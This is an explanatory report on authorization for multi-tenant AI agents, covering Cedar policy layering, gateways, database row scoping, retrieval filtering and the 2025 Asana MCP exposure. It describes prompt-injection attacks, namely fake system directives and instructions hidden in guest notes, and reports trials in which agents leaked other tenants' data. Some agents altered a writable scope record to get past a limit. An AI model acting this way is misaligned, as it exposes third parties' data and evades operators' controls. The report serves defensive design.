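AWS prefers separate stores for tenants with different rules, but OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, recommends a shared one. OpenFGA's *Multi-Tenant SaaS Authorization* puts all tenants in one store, where each record belongs to an organisation and users get access through their membership of it. Tenants can create their own roles, such as billing manager, without changing the shared model. In *Streamline Your Authorization Workflow with Auth0 FGA*, Aguiar gave similar advice to a developer who asked whether each store could be a tenant.

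The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. OpenFGA's pattern suits tenants that differ in who holds which role, because it stores roles as data and keeps the rules the same. The retailer and the clinic differ in their rules, such as the $200 limit, which is not a relationship between a user and an organisation.

Cerbos places a tenant's policy below a base policy in a hierarchy. It checks the most specific policy first and works upwards, and the chain can't have gaps. This suits a vendor that sets the main rules and lets tenants adjust them. However, Cerbos' *Scope Permissions* states that a lower policy overrides its parent by default, so the base policy doesn't limit what a tenant can allow until someone changes the setting. Olivier (2025), in *Advanced multi-tenant SaaS authorization with Cerbos*, shows the stricter setting on an invented HR product. A tenant writes a rule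 that lets its administrators export all company data, but the rule has no effect because the base policy doesn't allow that action.

A hierarchy can also undo the saving from separate layers. If the help desk put agents below tenants and workflows below agents, it would need 1 + 200 + 800 + 8,000 = 9,001 policies, more than the number of combinations. The company should put only tenants in the hierarchy and keep the agent and workflow objects outside it. With this arrangement and the stricter setting, a hierarchy probably suits the help desk best, because its tenants' rules differ and its global rules may have to change quickly. Separate stores would be better if tenants insisted on a stronger barrier between their policies.

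### Keeping tenants' decisions independent

Whichever design the company chooses, one tenant's rules and activity could still affect another's decisions. Fatmi's Faramesh preprint prohibits this. Each tenant has its own policies, identities and state, where state includes running totals and approvals. For any two different tenants i and j, the condition is:

```
Eval(A, P_i, S_i) does not depend on P_j or S_j
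```

Eval is the decision on action A, P is a tenant's policy and S is its state. If the clinic rewrites its policy or uses up its daily quota, the decision on the retailer's $40 refund must not change. Engineers could test this by running the same retailer calls twice with different clinic policies and comparing the decisions. Fatmi's benchmark measured speed, consistency and resistance to bypassing, but not separation between tenants.

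The condition excludes a $100,000 daily refund limit shared by the whole product, because one busy tenant could use it up and block everyone else. A shared quota on policy checks can have the same effect. If the clinic's traffic exhausts the quota and the system rejects calls it can't check, the retailer's refunds fail.

It also excludes some useful features. The help desk couldn't automatically block a fraudster at every tenant after one tenant reported the fraud, although the company could review the report and add the block to its global policy. That works only if the global policy counts as part of every tenant's own policy, because Fatmi's formula has no separate term for it. A decision about one tenant's user also couldn't depend on a sharing permission stored by another tenant, a feature OpenFGA offers.

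A rule can meet the condition and still expose another tenant's data. For example, a rule in the retailer's policy that let its agents read the clinic's records would meet the condition, because the decision would depend only on the retailer's policy and state.

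## How layered policies yield one decision

The help desk stores its rules in separate layers, but each tool call needs a single answer. To reach it, the enforcement point intersects the global, tenant, agent and workflow layers with a fifth, which covers the user whose request set the agent to work:

```
effective(t, a, w, u) = G ∩ T(t) ∩ A(a) ∩ W(w) ∩ Q(u)
```

Q(u) is the set of calls that the product may make at the request of user u. The effective permission is the set of calls that every layer allows. The risk tier then determines whether an allowed call runs at once, waits for a person's approval or is refused. A person can approve a waiting call but can't override a layer's refusal.

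### Why a layer can only narrow

When policy layers are combined by intersection, a call is allowed only if every layer allows it, so a new layer can remove calls but never add them. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a preprint partly from the company MACAW Security, builds a policy language on this rule. Each policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints. When the system combines two policies, it keeps only the resources that both allow, denies anything that either denies, and applies the tighter of any two constraints. If the platform caps refunds at $5,000 and a tenant caps them at $100, the limit is $100.

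The proof that adding a policy can't widen access follows directly from the definitions, but it doesn't establish that the policies are correct or what a missing layer should mean. In the system it covers, an absent policy adds no constraint, so a tenant without one gets everything the other layers allow. Default deny would prevent this.

Rajagopalan and Rao also rule out overrides, because a single exception would break the proof. If the retailer needs to refund $6,000 and the ceiling is $5,000, it has to either ask the vendor to raise the ceiling or make the payment outside the agent. Narrowing can also go too far. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers, so together they block every refund the first rule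 was meant to permit.

In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a preprint, each operation carries a token for the person who started it, the agent's own identity, and details such as the incident that triggered it. Access is the intersection of what all three allow, so an agent can never do more than the person it works for. That suits an employee who delegates work to an agent, but it would stop the help desk from paying any refunds, because a shopper has no right to issue one. For actions like refunds, the user layer Q(u) therefore has to describe what customers may ask for, such as a refund on their own order. For reading data, the strict rule is right, because a customer who can't open a record shouldn't get it through an agent.

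The intersection is also computed for one call at a time. The account agent may read a ticket and may send an email, but doing one after the other can send a patient's details outside the clinic. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that permission to access a document need not include permission to send it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with a final layer that removes one permission from each risky pair, unless company policy expressly gives the department both. The layer's rules don't depend on the text of the task, so an injected instruction can't change them. Another approach is to check the agent's history. InfoQ (2026) lists, among the constraints teams want, a ban on contacting outside parties after an agent has accessed confidential data. AWS's Dogwood language can express such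 rules.

### Cedar and the union trap

Cedar doesn't compute an intersection by itself. Cedar's documentation gives its procedure for deciding a request:

1. If any forbid policy matches, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy matches, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The order of the policies makes no difference. Anyone reading a forbid can rely on it whatever permits other people write later, which makes a large collection much easier to understand. But a single matching permit is enough to allow a call that no forbid covers. Someone who thinks in layers can easily write this, with the names simplified:

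```
// global ceiling
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };

// the retailer's rule
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { principal.hasTag("tenant") &&
       principal.getTag("tenant") == "retailer" &&
       context.input.amount <= context.input.refundable };
```

Suppose the billing agent tries to refund $3,000 on a $150 order. The retailer's rule doesn't match, because the amount exceeds what the customer paid. The global rule does match, so Cedar allows the refund. The global rule was meant as a ceiling, but it grants the permission to every tenant. If all five layers contain only permits, the result is the union G ∪ T ∪ A ∪ W ∪ Q, and each new layer can only add to it.

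One repair is to write the ceiling as a forbid with an exception:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

The $3,000 refund now fails because no permit matches it. A $6,000 refund on a $6,000 order fails too, because the forbid matches. The word "unless" is easy to misread here. As AWS explains, it only says when the forbid doesn't apply and never grants permission, so a legitimate refund still needs a permit from somewhere. The help desk could keep its permits in the tenant layer and write the other four layers as forbids on everything outside their own sets:

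```
T − (not G ∪ not A ∪ not W ∪ not Q) = T ∩ G ∩ A ∩ W ∩ Q
```

This depends on each tenant's permits naming that tenant. If the retailer's administrator left out the line that checks the tenant tag, the permit would let the agents issue refunds for any tenant that hadn't banned them.

The other repair is to evaluate each layer separately and require every answer to be "allow":

```
decision = Cedar(global, call)   AND Cedar(tenant, call)
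       AND Cedar(agent, call)    AND Cedar(workflow, call)
       AND Cedar(user, call)
```

A careless permit in one layer can't loosen another, and the enforcement point loads only the relevant tenant's policies. But every layer must permit every legitimate call. The clinic's policy object contains only a forbid, so on its own it would deny every call, even read_ticket. The clinic's layer would also need a broad permit.

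Separate evaluation is the sturdier design for a company that builds its own enforcement point, but it fits less well with AgentCore. AWS's *PolicyEngine* states that each gateway can have one policy engine, so the company would have to check the other layers in its own code or use the forbid policies.

### A $150 refund at the retailer

A customer of the retailer has returned a $150 coat and written in for the money. The retailer's agents have already refunded $600 today without approval. The billing agent's model reads the ticket and writes this call:

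```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"ticket": "T-2207", "order": "O-5531", "amount": 150}}
```

The program that runs the agent sends the call and a login token to the gateway. The enforcement point needs more facts than the call contains, and most of them should come from sources the model can't write to.

| Attribute | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | The model's call |
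| Amount | $150 | The model's call |
| Order | O-5531 | The model's call, checked against the customer's orders |
| Tenant | Retailer | The login token |
| Agent | Billing | The login token |
| Workflow and ticket | Refund request, T-2207 | The job record that the help desk created when the ticket arrived |
| Customer | The coat's buyer | The ticket record |
| Amount still refundable, and card | $150, original card | The orders database |
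| Unapproved refunds today | $600 | The shared counter |

The help desk would copy the tenant into the token at login, the same way code in an AWS sample copies a user's department from the account record. AgentCore's gateway then builds a Cedar request from the token and the call. It takes the principal from the token's subject field, the action from the tool's name and the context from the arguments, and it adds the token's other claims to the principal as tags.

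Cedar can't look anything up in a database, so something else must supply the order's price. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of an AWS article, describes interceptors, custom code that the gateway runs before Cedar. An interceptor can fetch the refundable amount and add it to the call's arguments. However, AgentCore's conditions can read only inputs that the tool declares, so the refund tool would have to declare "refundable" as an input, and the model could then fill it in with any figure. The interceptor must therefore overwrite any existing value, as the one in AWS's sample does.

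With the facts in place, the five layers and the risk tier give these answers for the retailer, and for the clinic if its billing agent makes the equivalent call:

| Layer | What it checks | Retailer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Refund is at most $5,000 and the order belongs to the tenant | Allow | Allow |
| Tenant | The tenant's own refund rules | Allow | Refuse |
| Agent | The billing agent may use issue_refund | Allow | Allow |
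| Workflow | A refund request may end in a refund | Allow | Allow |
| User | The customer on the ticket placed the order | Allow | Allow |
| Risk tier | At most $200, and at most $1,000 unapproved in a day | Run at once | Not reached |

At the retailer, the $150 refund is below the $200 threshold and brings the day's total to $750, so nobody has to approve it. The enforcement point reserves the $150 in the counter and records its decision. The gateway then calls the refund tool with its own credential, which the agent never holds, and the tool returns the money to the original card.

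### The same call at the clinic

If a patient has overpaid by $150, the clinic's billing agent might make the same kind of call with a different ticket and order. The token now identifies the clinic, and the tenant layer refuses the call even though the other four layers allow it. The enforcement point logs the refusal and passes the ticket to the clinic's staff.

The log should show which rule stopped the refund. Cedar returns the policies that determined its decision, so its response would include the clinic's ban. When it denies a call because no permit matched, it returns no policies, and an engineer has to work out which permit was missing. Evaluating the layers separately would at least show which layer denied the call.

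After the refusal, the agent may try another approach. AWS says agents can find several ways to solve a problem, and the clinic's object doesn't mention credit notes. Unless add_credit_note shares a permission with issue_refund, the agent could immediately give the patient $150 of credit.

### Why the rules can't live in the prompt

Guidance from September 2026 argues firmly against putting rules like the company's refund rules only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote it with three AWS security specialists for companies that already run or build agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they conclude that "the model is never the control", warning that prompts can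 be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

They want the system to limit each query to the user's permissions when it fetches data, and to filter the results before they reach the model. For actions, they rank default deny at the tool call above every other pattern in agent security and suggest Cedar or Open Policy Agent to enforce it in large deployments. If an action could do serious harm, a person has to review it even when the system's confidence is high.

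This is expert advice rather than a measurement, and AWS sells a product that does what it recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (Conijn, 2026) gives the example of an expense tool whose description limits it to $50. If an attacker's text gets the model to call the tool with $2,000, the description can't stop the payment, but a check on the amount outside the model blocks it regardless of what the model has read. Prompts are still useful for telling the agent its limits, so that it doesn't propose calls that will fail.

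### Checking calls at a gateway

AgentCore checks calls at its gateway and denies them by default. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a policy engine with no policies denies everything.

Developers could instead put the checks in each tool's code. Conijn recommends checking in both places and prefers not to rely on the tools alone. Checks in the tools end up scattered across several teams and programming languages, and someone may weaken one while tidying the code. Rules at the gateway sit in one place where a security team can read them. However, a check in the tool still works when a call bypasses the gateway.

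AgentCore can also hide tools. When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. At the clinic, issue_refund wouldn't appear in the billing agent's list. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* says that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to choose the wrong one or take an inefficient path, so a shorter list should also improve the agent's work.

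Hiding tools from an agent reduces mistakes, but only the check on each call enforces the policy. AWS claims that hiding removes a whole class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool that it doesn't know exists. That claim is too strong, because a ticket could contain the tool's name, or the model could guess an obvious name like "issue_refund". An agent may also hold a list from before the clinic introduced its ban. Hiding also works only for tools that are never allowed. The retailer's agent must see issue_refund to pay $150, so the list can't stop it from trying to pay $15,000.

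The sources offer little solid evidence on how much time the policy check adds. The AWS article that HKU SPACE reposted says Cedar evaluates a policy in under 1 millisecond but shows no measurement, and Rajagopalan and Rao report overhead below a millisecond for their own system. Neither figure covers the total time a request spends in a gateway. An interceptor must start up and query a database, which probably takes longer than the decision itself. AWS's *interface IPolicyEngine* lists a metric for authorization latency, so a company using AgentCore can measure the latency of its own system.

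### Where enforcement breaks

The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it. If the billing agent's program also holds a key for the payment provider, a compromised agent that can run code could use the key directly and issue a refund without any Cedar policy check. An agent on AgentCore runs with an execution role, a set of AWS permissions that AWS says applies to everything the agent does. The agent can request temporary credentials with narrower permissions, but a compromised agent could keep using the role's full permissions. The company should remove the payment permission from the role and keep the key at the gateway. The refund tool should also reject calls that don't come from the gateway, in line with AWS guidance to require authentication and authorization for every tool call.

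A gateway can also be in the path and still block nothing. AgentCore has a LOG_ONLY mode for trying out policies on real traffic. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* warns that if a team attaches the whole engine in that mode, the gateway ignores its decisions, including those of active forbids. Until someone switches the mode, the engine logs forbidden calls but does not block them.

Missing attributes are harder to notice because Cedar skips any policy whose condition produces an error. Skipping a permit is safe because it can't allow any additional calls, but skipping a forbid can allow a call that should be blocked. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a rule that forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. For other networks, the system omits the field when it should set it to false. The condition then produces an error,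 Cedar skips the forbid, and a general permit allows the connection.

Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because they were more worried that an application with 100 working policies might start refusing every request if the 101st had an error. Policy authors can avoid errors from missing fields by checking that a field exists before they use it, and a schema can catch a missing check before the policy goes live. A company that runs Cedar itself can also refuse any call whose evaluation reported an error. That seems the better choice for refunds and outside email, even if a faulty rule occasionally stops legitimate work.

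A condition can also wrongly allow access when it runs without errors. In the AWS sample that HKU SPACE reposted, an insurer doesn't want users in the EU to see individual claims. The interceptor looks up each user's region in a table and writes "UNKNOWN" if it finds none. A general permit allows every tool, and the two regional forbids match only "EU" and "RESTRICTED". An EU user who is missing from the table therefore gets the same access as an American user. A forbid that applied unless the region was on an approved list would have blocked that user.

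The product also needs a rule for when the policy engine doesn't respond. A developer might treat a timeout as permission to continue, to keep the product running. If the engine were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, the help desk's agents would then have no limits from any layer for almost nine hours, and an attacker who could overload the engine could choose which hours. Refusing every call is safer but stops work for all 200 tenants. Keeping a copy of the policies at each enforcement point makes that outage less likely, though the copy may still allow something for which a tenant has just withdrawn permission. If the engine still can't respond, the help desk could reasonably let the reporting agent go on reading statistics, but it should refuse anything that moves money, sends data out or closes an account.

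Finally, a tool can be too coarse for any policy to check. The insurer's agent has a tool called text_to_sql, which turns a request in plain words into a database query. Cedar receives the request as one piece of text, and its simple wildcards can't reliably distinguish a request for a harmless total from one for a list of named claimants. The EU rule covers the two tools that return individual claims but omits text_to_sql, so a European claims adjuster could probably use it to get the same records. The sample's database does filter rows and columns by the user's role, which limits the damage, but the article describes no filter by region.

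The help desk has a milder form of the same problem. A rule for send_email can check the recipient's address, but it can't detect whether the body of the message contains another patient's test results. The company can replace a broad tool with several narrow ones, such as one that sends only appointment reminders from a fixed template. When a tool has to stay broad, the database should enforce the limit, because it can withhold rows the agent isn't allowed to see however the agent phrases its query.

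## Limiting an agent to one tenant's data

A database can withhold other tenants' rows only if each query is tied to a tenant. In most multi-tenant software, the program making the request names the tenant, and the server checks that the requester is allowed to access that tenant's data. That check isn't enough when the program is an agent whose credential covers several tenants.

### Why checking the tenant is not enough

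Suppose an outside support firm answers tickets for three of the help desk's tenants: the retailer, the clinic and a gym. Its staff sign in once, and the agents that assist them use a credential for all three. The tool for finding customers takes the tenant as an argument:

```
{"name": "search_customers",
 "arguments": {"tenant": "retailer", "name": "Smith"}}
```

A ticket to the retailer might contain hidden instructions to look up the clinic's patients. If the model follows them, it writes "clinic" instead of "retailer" in its request. The server confirms that the support firm may use the clinic's data and returns the records. The check works as designed, but it only covers what the firm may use, not what this ticket needs.

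Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain why the same check is safe with ordinary software. An ordinary program's code determines which tenant a request names, so an attacker has to change the code or steal the credential. With an agent, prompt injection is enough. The title refers to a confused deputy whose choices are partly random. A compromised agent of this kind can read:

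```
Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t)     over every tenant t in E(p)
```

Here p is the principal, E(p) is its entitlement, and Rows(t) is all of tenant t's data. The support firm's entitlement covers three tenants with 5,000 customer records each, so the agent can reach 15,000 records while working on a ticket that concerns only one tenant.

For a user who belongs to a single tenant, E(p) contains only that tenant and the check is enough. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel booking and management system in which each hotel is a tenant. Most users were entitled to only a few hotels' data, but companies that operate many hotels were entitled to far more.

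### Five invariants

Their solution is to stop the model's output from affecting which tenant's data it receives. The design has five invariants, which are properties that the system must always keep:

- Interface invariance: no tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
- Cryptographic context binding: the server takes the entitlement only from a login token whose signature it has verified.
- Enforcement relocation: a layer below the tools adds the tenant condition to every query.
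- Transitive scope closure: the condition covers every table that a query touches, not only the main one.
- Egress minimization: one function removes unneeded personal data from all tool results.

At the help desk, interface invariance would reduce the search tool to `search_customers(name)`. A ticket might still lead the model to look for the clinic's patients, but the model could not specify the clinic in a call.

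The code that reads the token must be written carefully. An early version of the hotel system's code accepted digits from other scripts, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant. After the fix, Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of altered claim, and none widened access. The live server also refused every request they sent with a missing, altered or otherwise invalid credential, but they didn't test whether it accepted a valid one.

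These invariants don't by themselves confine the support firm's agent to the retailer. Baig and colleagues argue only that every returned row will belong to some tenant in E(p), so the allowed rows are the same as in the formula. A token that lists three tenants still gives access to all three. For users who work with several tenants, the design adds a tool that lists the permitted tenants and lets the agent pick one, but an attacker who controls the agent also controls that choice.

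The help desk would do better to let the employee choose the tenant on screen and then issue a token for that tenant alone. The agent could then reach 5,000 records instead of 15,000, but an employee who wants to compare all three tenants would need three sessions.

Developers easily overlook joins, which combine rows from several tables. A query might select the retailer's tickets correctly and then add customer details from a second table without a tenant condition. The hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the table links they audited crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The worst link crossed one in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

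Removing personal data limits what a mistake can disclose, although it doesn't separate tenants. The hotel system masks telephone numbers and email addresses and shortens dates of birth to the year. It keeps guests' names because reception staff need them. In a sample of 500 records, no complete telephone number or email address remained.

### Enforcing the limit in the database or in one module

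If each tool's developer has to add the tenant condition, then with 12 tools that each use 10 tables, there are 120 places where someone could forget it. A query without the condition returns other tenants' rows and raises no error. Baig and colleagues compare two places where a system can add the condition once for all tools.

The database engine is the stronger of the two. With row-level security, the database itself restricts every query on a table:

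```
the tool sends:     SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'

the database runs:  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'
                    AND tenant = <the tenant of this session>
```

PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this feature, but MySQL, which the hotel system uses, doesn't. Baig and colleagues imitate it with views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The application's account can read the views but not the tables behind them, so a direct query to a table fails. The imitation is weaker than the real feature because it keeps the session's scope in a variable that the application's account can change, whereas some other databases can make the scope read-only.

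The alternative is a single module in the application that builds every query. It always adds the tenant condition and rejects any query a developer has written directly in SQL. This prevents the same omissions without changing the database. However, the application's database account can still read every tenant's rows, so any code that opens its own connection can too.

The hotel system uses the module in production. Baig and colleagues analysed its code and found no tool that bypassed the module. They tried the views only on a local copy, because changing the production database required approval. A new product like the help desk has no such obstacle and should use row-level security from the start.

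### Keeping the filter fast

A filter for one tenant is quick because the database can use an index to go straight to that tenant's rows. A filter for a set of tenants can be much slower. The obvious way to compare each row with a list stored in the session is to use a function such as MySQL's JSON_CONTAINS, but because the tenant column is then inside a function, MySQL can't jump to the right entries and reads the whole index.

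With three tenants in the list, the median query on the hotel system's largest indexed table took 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues fixed this with another MySQL function, JSON_TABLE, which turns the list into a small temporary table so that MySQL can look up each tenant in the index. The new query returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster.

The repair requires an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the audited tables lacked. It also works only with the views. The production module writes the list of tenants into each query, and somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, MySQL switched to a different index and the median time rose from about 1.1 seconds to 10 seconds. The view-based version took about 1.5 seconds with 20 tenants. Baig and colleagues attribute the jump to a missing index, but they couldn't add one to their read-only copy to test this. A token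 for one tenant avoids these lists, so it may be faster as well as safer for the support firm.

### Removing the tenant argument

To measure what the tenant argument does, Baig and colleagues gave agents a task at one hotel, on behalf of a user entitled to three. They compared three versions of the tools:

- a hotel argument, which the server checked against the user's entitlement
- no hotel argument, with the session determining the hotel
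- a hotel argument with the same check, plus a standing instruction in the prompt never to retrieve another hotel's data

The 373 trials covered eight model configurations: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini, three GPT-5.6 models and two small open models. In some trials the user asked for another hotel's figures, saying they were for a comparison. In others, the agent received a message that posed as a high-level system directive, or found an instruction hidden in a guest's note. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log and ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

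When the tool had a hotel argument and the prompt had no rule, agents obtained another hotel's data in these trials:

| Model | Plausible request | Fake directive | Instruction in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
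| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

The plausible request leaked data in 26 of 41 trials. In all 26, the agent requested the other hotel's data and the server returned it because the user was entitled to access that hotel. The GPT-5.6 models, the newest OpenAI models tested, declined all 15 requests. Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection but complied with every plausible request, so a model that resists obvious attacks may still comply with a polite message.

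It is debatable whether those 26 cases were leaks, because the user was entitled to data from all three hotels and a manager might well want to compare them. Baig and colleagues count any row from outside the task's hotel as a leak. They reply that a model can't settle whether such a request is legitimate, because that is a question of authority. The injections, which succeeded in 46 of 132 trials, are clearer evidence of harm.

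When the tool had no hotel argument, it accepted no calls for another hotel in the 56 trials with the plausible request. Some agents got another hotel's data by altering a scope record that the researchers had left writable, so a system has to protect the scope cryptographically, for example in a signed token. With the prompt rule, the plausible request led to no leaks in 33 trials. The injections failed in all 108 trials that used either the tool without a hotel argument or the prompt rule.

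### Why a zero from an interface differs from a zero from behaviour

With the prompt rule, the models leaked no data in 33 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 10% for the leak rate. If the true rate were 5%, 33 trials would still show no leaks about 18% of the time, and a help desk with 1,000 such requests a day would leak data about 50 times a day. The rate also depends on how the model behaves, so it could change whenever the developer updates the model or someone edits the prompt.

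The evidence for the rule is weaker than the 33 trials suggest, because 15 of them used GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the same request without a rule. Only Claude Opus 5 showed an effect, leaking data in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. The rule was not tested on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models on which the most injections succeeded.

The zero for the tool without a hotel argument comes from the tool's definition. A call can't name a hotel if the tool has no field for one, whatever the model has read, so more trials would give the same result. This is true only while the agent has no other route to the data, such as a fault in the session code or a second tool that still takes a hotel argument. Engineers can look for such routes by reading and testing the code, which is easier than predicting what a model will do.

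*The Stochastic Deputy* is not peer-reviewed, and three of its four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the hotel system. The samples are small, with only four trials per open model, so the table is a poor guide to choosing a model. The case for removing the tool's argument depends much less on these numbers, because anyone can confirm it by reading the tool's definition.

### Search ranks by relevance

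Agents often find information by searching text instead of querying a table. At the retailer, an agent might search past tickets for one similar to "my parcel arrived empty". In vector search, software converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

If all tenants' tickets are in one collection, the closest match may belong to another shop. Keyword search has the same weakness, because its scores also say nothing about who may read a passage. *Securing the Agent* adds the missing condition:

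```
results = every document d where  relevance(q, d) > θ
                             and  P(u, d) = permit
```

Here q is the query, θ is the minimum relevance, and P(u, d) is whether the policy allows user u to read document d.

Two Red Hat employees presented this work at an ACM conference in May 2026. They built the filter into OGX, an open-source agent framework, and tested it there. They created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. The main tests ran the loop of model and tool calls either in the client's program or on the server, each with and without the filter. Each of these four setups received 300 permitted queries, 300 attempts to find another tenant's documents and 90 prompt injections. The six experiments covered leakage, resistance to injection, latency, throughput, search quality and the effect of larger collections.

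The filter reduced the share of attempts that returned at least one passage from another tenant from 98–100% to zero. Without it, 72 of 90 injections retrieved another tenant's data in the client setup and 56 of 90 did in the server setup. No injection succeeded with the filter in place, however it was worded, because the filter did not rely on the model.

A leak rate near 100% is expected when a finance user searches for engineering documents and nothing prevents it. The result confirms that ranking gives no protection, but it doesn't measure how often real products leak. In a separate test using artificial vectors that were very similar across tenants, 52% of unfiltered queries returned another tenant's data. Filtering also raised the share of relevant passages among the top five in those searches from 20% to 43%.

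The filter worked as well in the client's program as on the server, provided the program called it. A compromised client could call the unfiltered search instead. The help desk should therefore run the filter on its own servers, where a client can't skip it.

Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's document store took about 5, and the policy decision took less than 1. Users would hardly notice this delay because the language model took between 3 and 7 seconds. But the authentication server was a simple stand-in, and a real one might be slower. Moving the whole loop to the server added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved throughput under heavy load.

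### Filtering before or after the search

If the product filters before ranking, it ranks only the tenant's own documents. If it filters afterwards, it ranks every tenant's documents together and then discards those the user may not read, which can leave almost no results. Neither method passes another tenant's text to the model.

Suppose the help desk's 200 tenants have equal numbers of similar tickets, and an agent at the retailer needs five results. The search fetches the 25 closest tickets from all tenants and removes the ones that don't belong to the retailer. On average, 25 ÷ 200 = 0.125 tickets remain, and about 88% of searches return nothing. The search would have to fetch 1,000 tickets to leave about five, and it would have to fetch more as tenants joined.

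*Securing the Agent* tested filtering by tenant after the search. It used sqlite-vec, a small search extension for the SQLite database, and fetched five times as many passages as needed before filtering. Recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds, fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. The paper recommends databases such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, which can apply the tenant filter during the search and so keep full recall.

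Poor recall can cause harm even when no data leaks. An agent that fails to find a customer's complaint may tell them that no record of it exists. Reports of missing results could also tempt a developer to loosen the filter.

Filtering before ranking works only if the database applies the filter correctly, so OGX filters the results again afterwards. In the tests, the second filter took 0.7 to 3 milliseconds. Neither filter helps if someone stores a document under the wrong tenant, because both rely on the same tenant label. The help desk should set the label automatically when a document arrives and let nobody edit it.

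### Caches, memory and conversation history

Data that an agent has already retrieved can leak without a new query. *Securing the Agent* names conversation history and cached tool results as risks, though it reports no separate test of either. Its design stores both by tenant and rechecks authorization at every conversation turn.

Removing the tenant argument makes a poorly designed cache more likely to leak data between tenants. Many caches store each result under the tool's name and arguments, so search_customers("Smith") now looks the same whether it comes from the retailer or the clinic. If the retailer's agent makes the call first, the clinic's agent could receive the retailer's customers. The cache therefore has to store results under the tenant from the login token too, and under the user if people at the same tenant are allowed to see different records.

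Database connections can carry over data in a similar way. Opening a connection is slow, so many applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them across requests. If a connection still has the retailer's scope when the clinic's request uses it, a correct query will return the retailer's rows. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which added 638 milliseconds over their private network. They now think a pool that resets the scope each time would be better, although they haven't built one. A faulty reset would cause the same leak they wanted to prevent.

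An agent's memory is the notes it saves for later tasks. If the account agent keeps one set of notes for all 200 tenants and searches them by relevance, the notes have the same problem as the shared ticket collection. Each note needs a tenant label, and each search needs to filter by that label.

Conversation history is harder to divide. An employee of the support firm might finish a retailer ticket and start on a clinic ticket in the same conversation. The retailer's records would still be in the model's input and could end up in an email to a patient. A check on new queries wouldn't catch this, because the agent wouldn't need to make one. Frameworks such as OGX also summarize long conversations, and a summary that mixes two tenants' data can't safely be assigned to either. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation whenever the tenant changes.

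No filter can remove what a model learned in training, and *Securing the Agent* excludes this knowledge from its guarantee. If the company trained a shared model on all its tenants' tickets, the model might repeat one tenant's data to another even if every query and cache worked correctly.

### Asana's exposure of customer data in 2025

Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let outside AI assistants read and change its customers' data. Asana's *MCP Server* warned that this was an experimental beta and that users might encounter bugs. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could show one customer's data to another, and it took the server offline.

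The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which said that other users of the MCP server might have been able to see their projects, tasks and similar items, within the limits of each user's permissions. Asana said that nobody had hacked its systems. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports Asana's estimate that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, which is less than 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers.

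UpGuard reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another customer's data. Asana still asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule this out.

Asana's public status posts, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the server as under maintenance on 5 June and did not mention a bug until 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect deliberately.

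Asana's statements at the time didn't explain the cause. Lyons, writing for The Register that June, found no details of the coding error in the company's incident report, though a spokesperson promised a fuller one. Outsiders offered their own explanations:

- In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), one editor called it a logic flaw and another blamed incomplete enforcement of access control.
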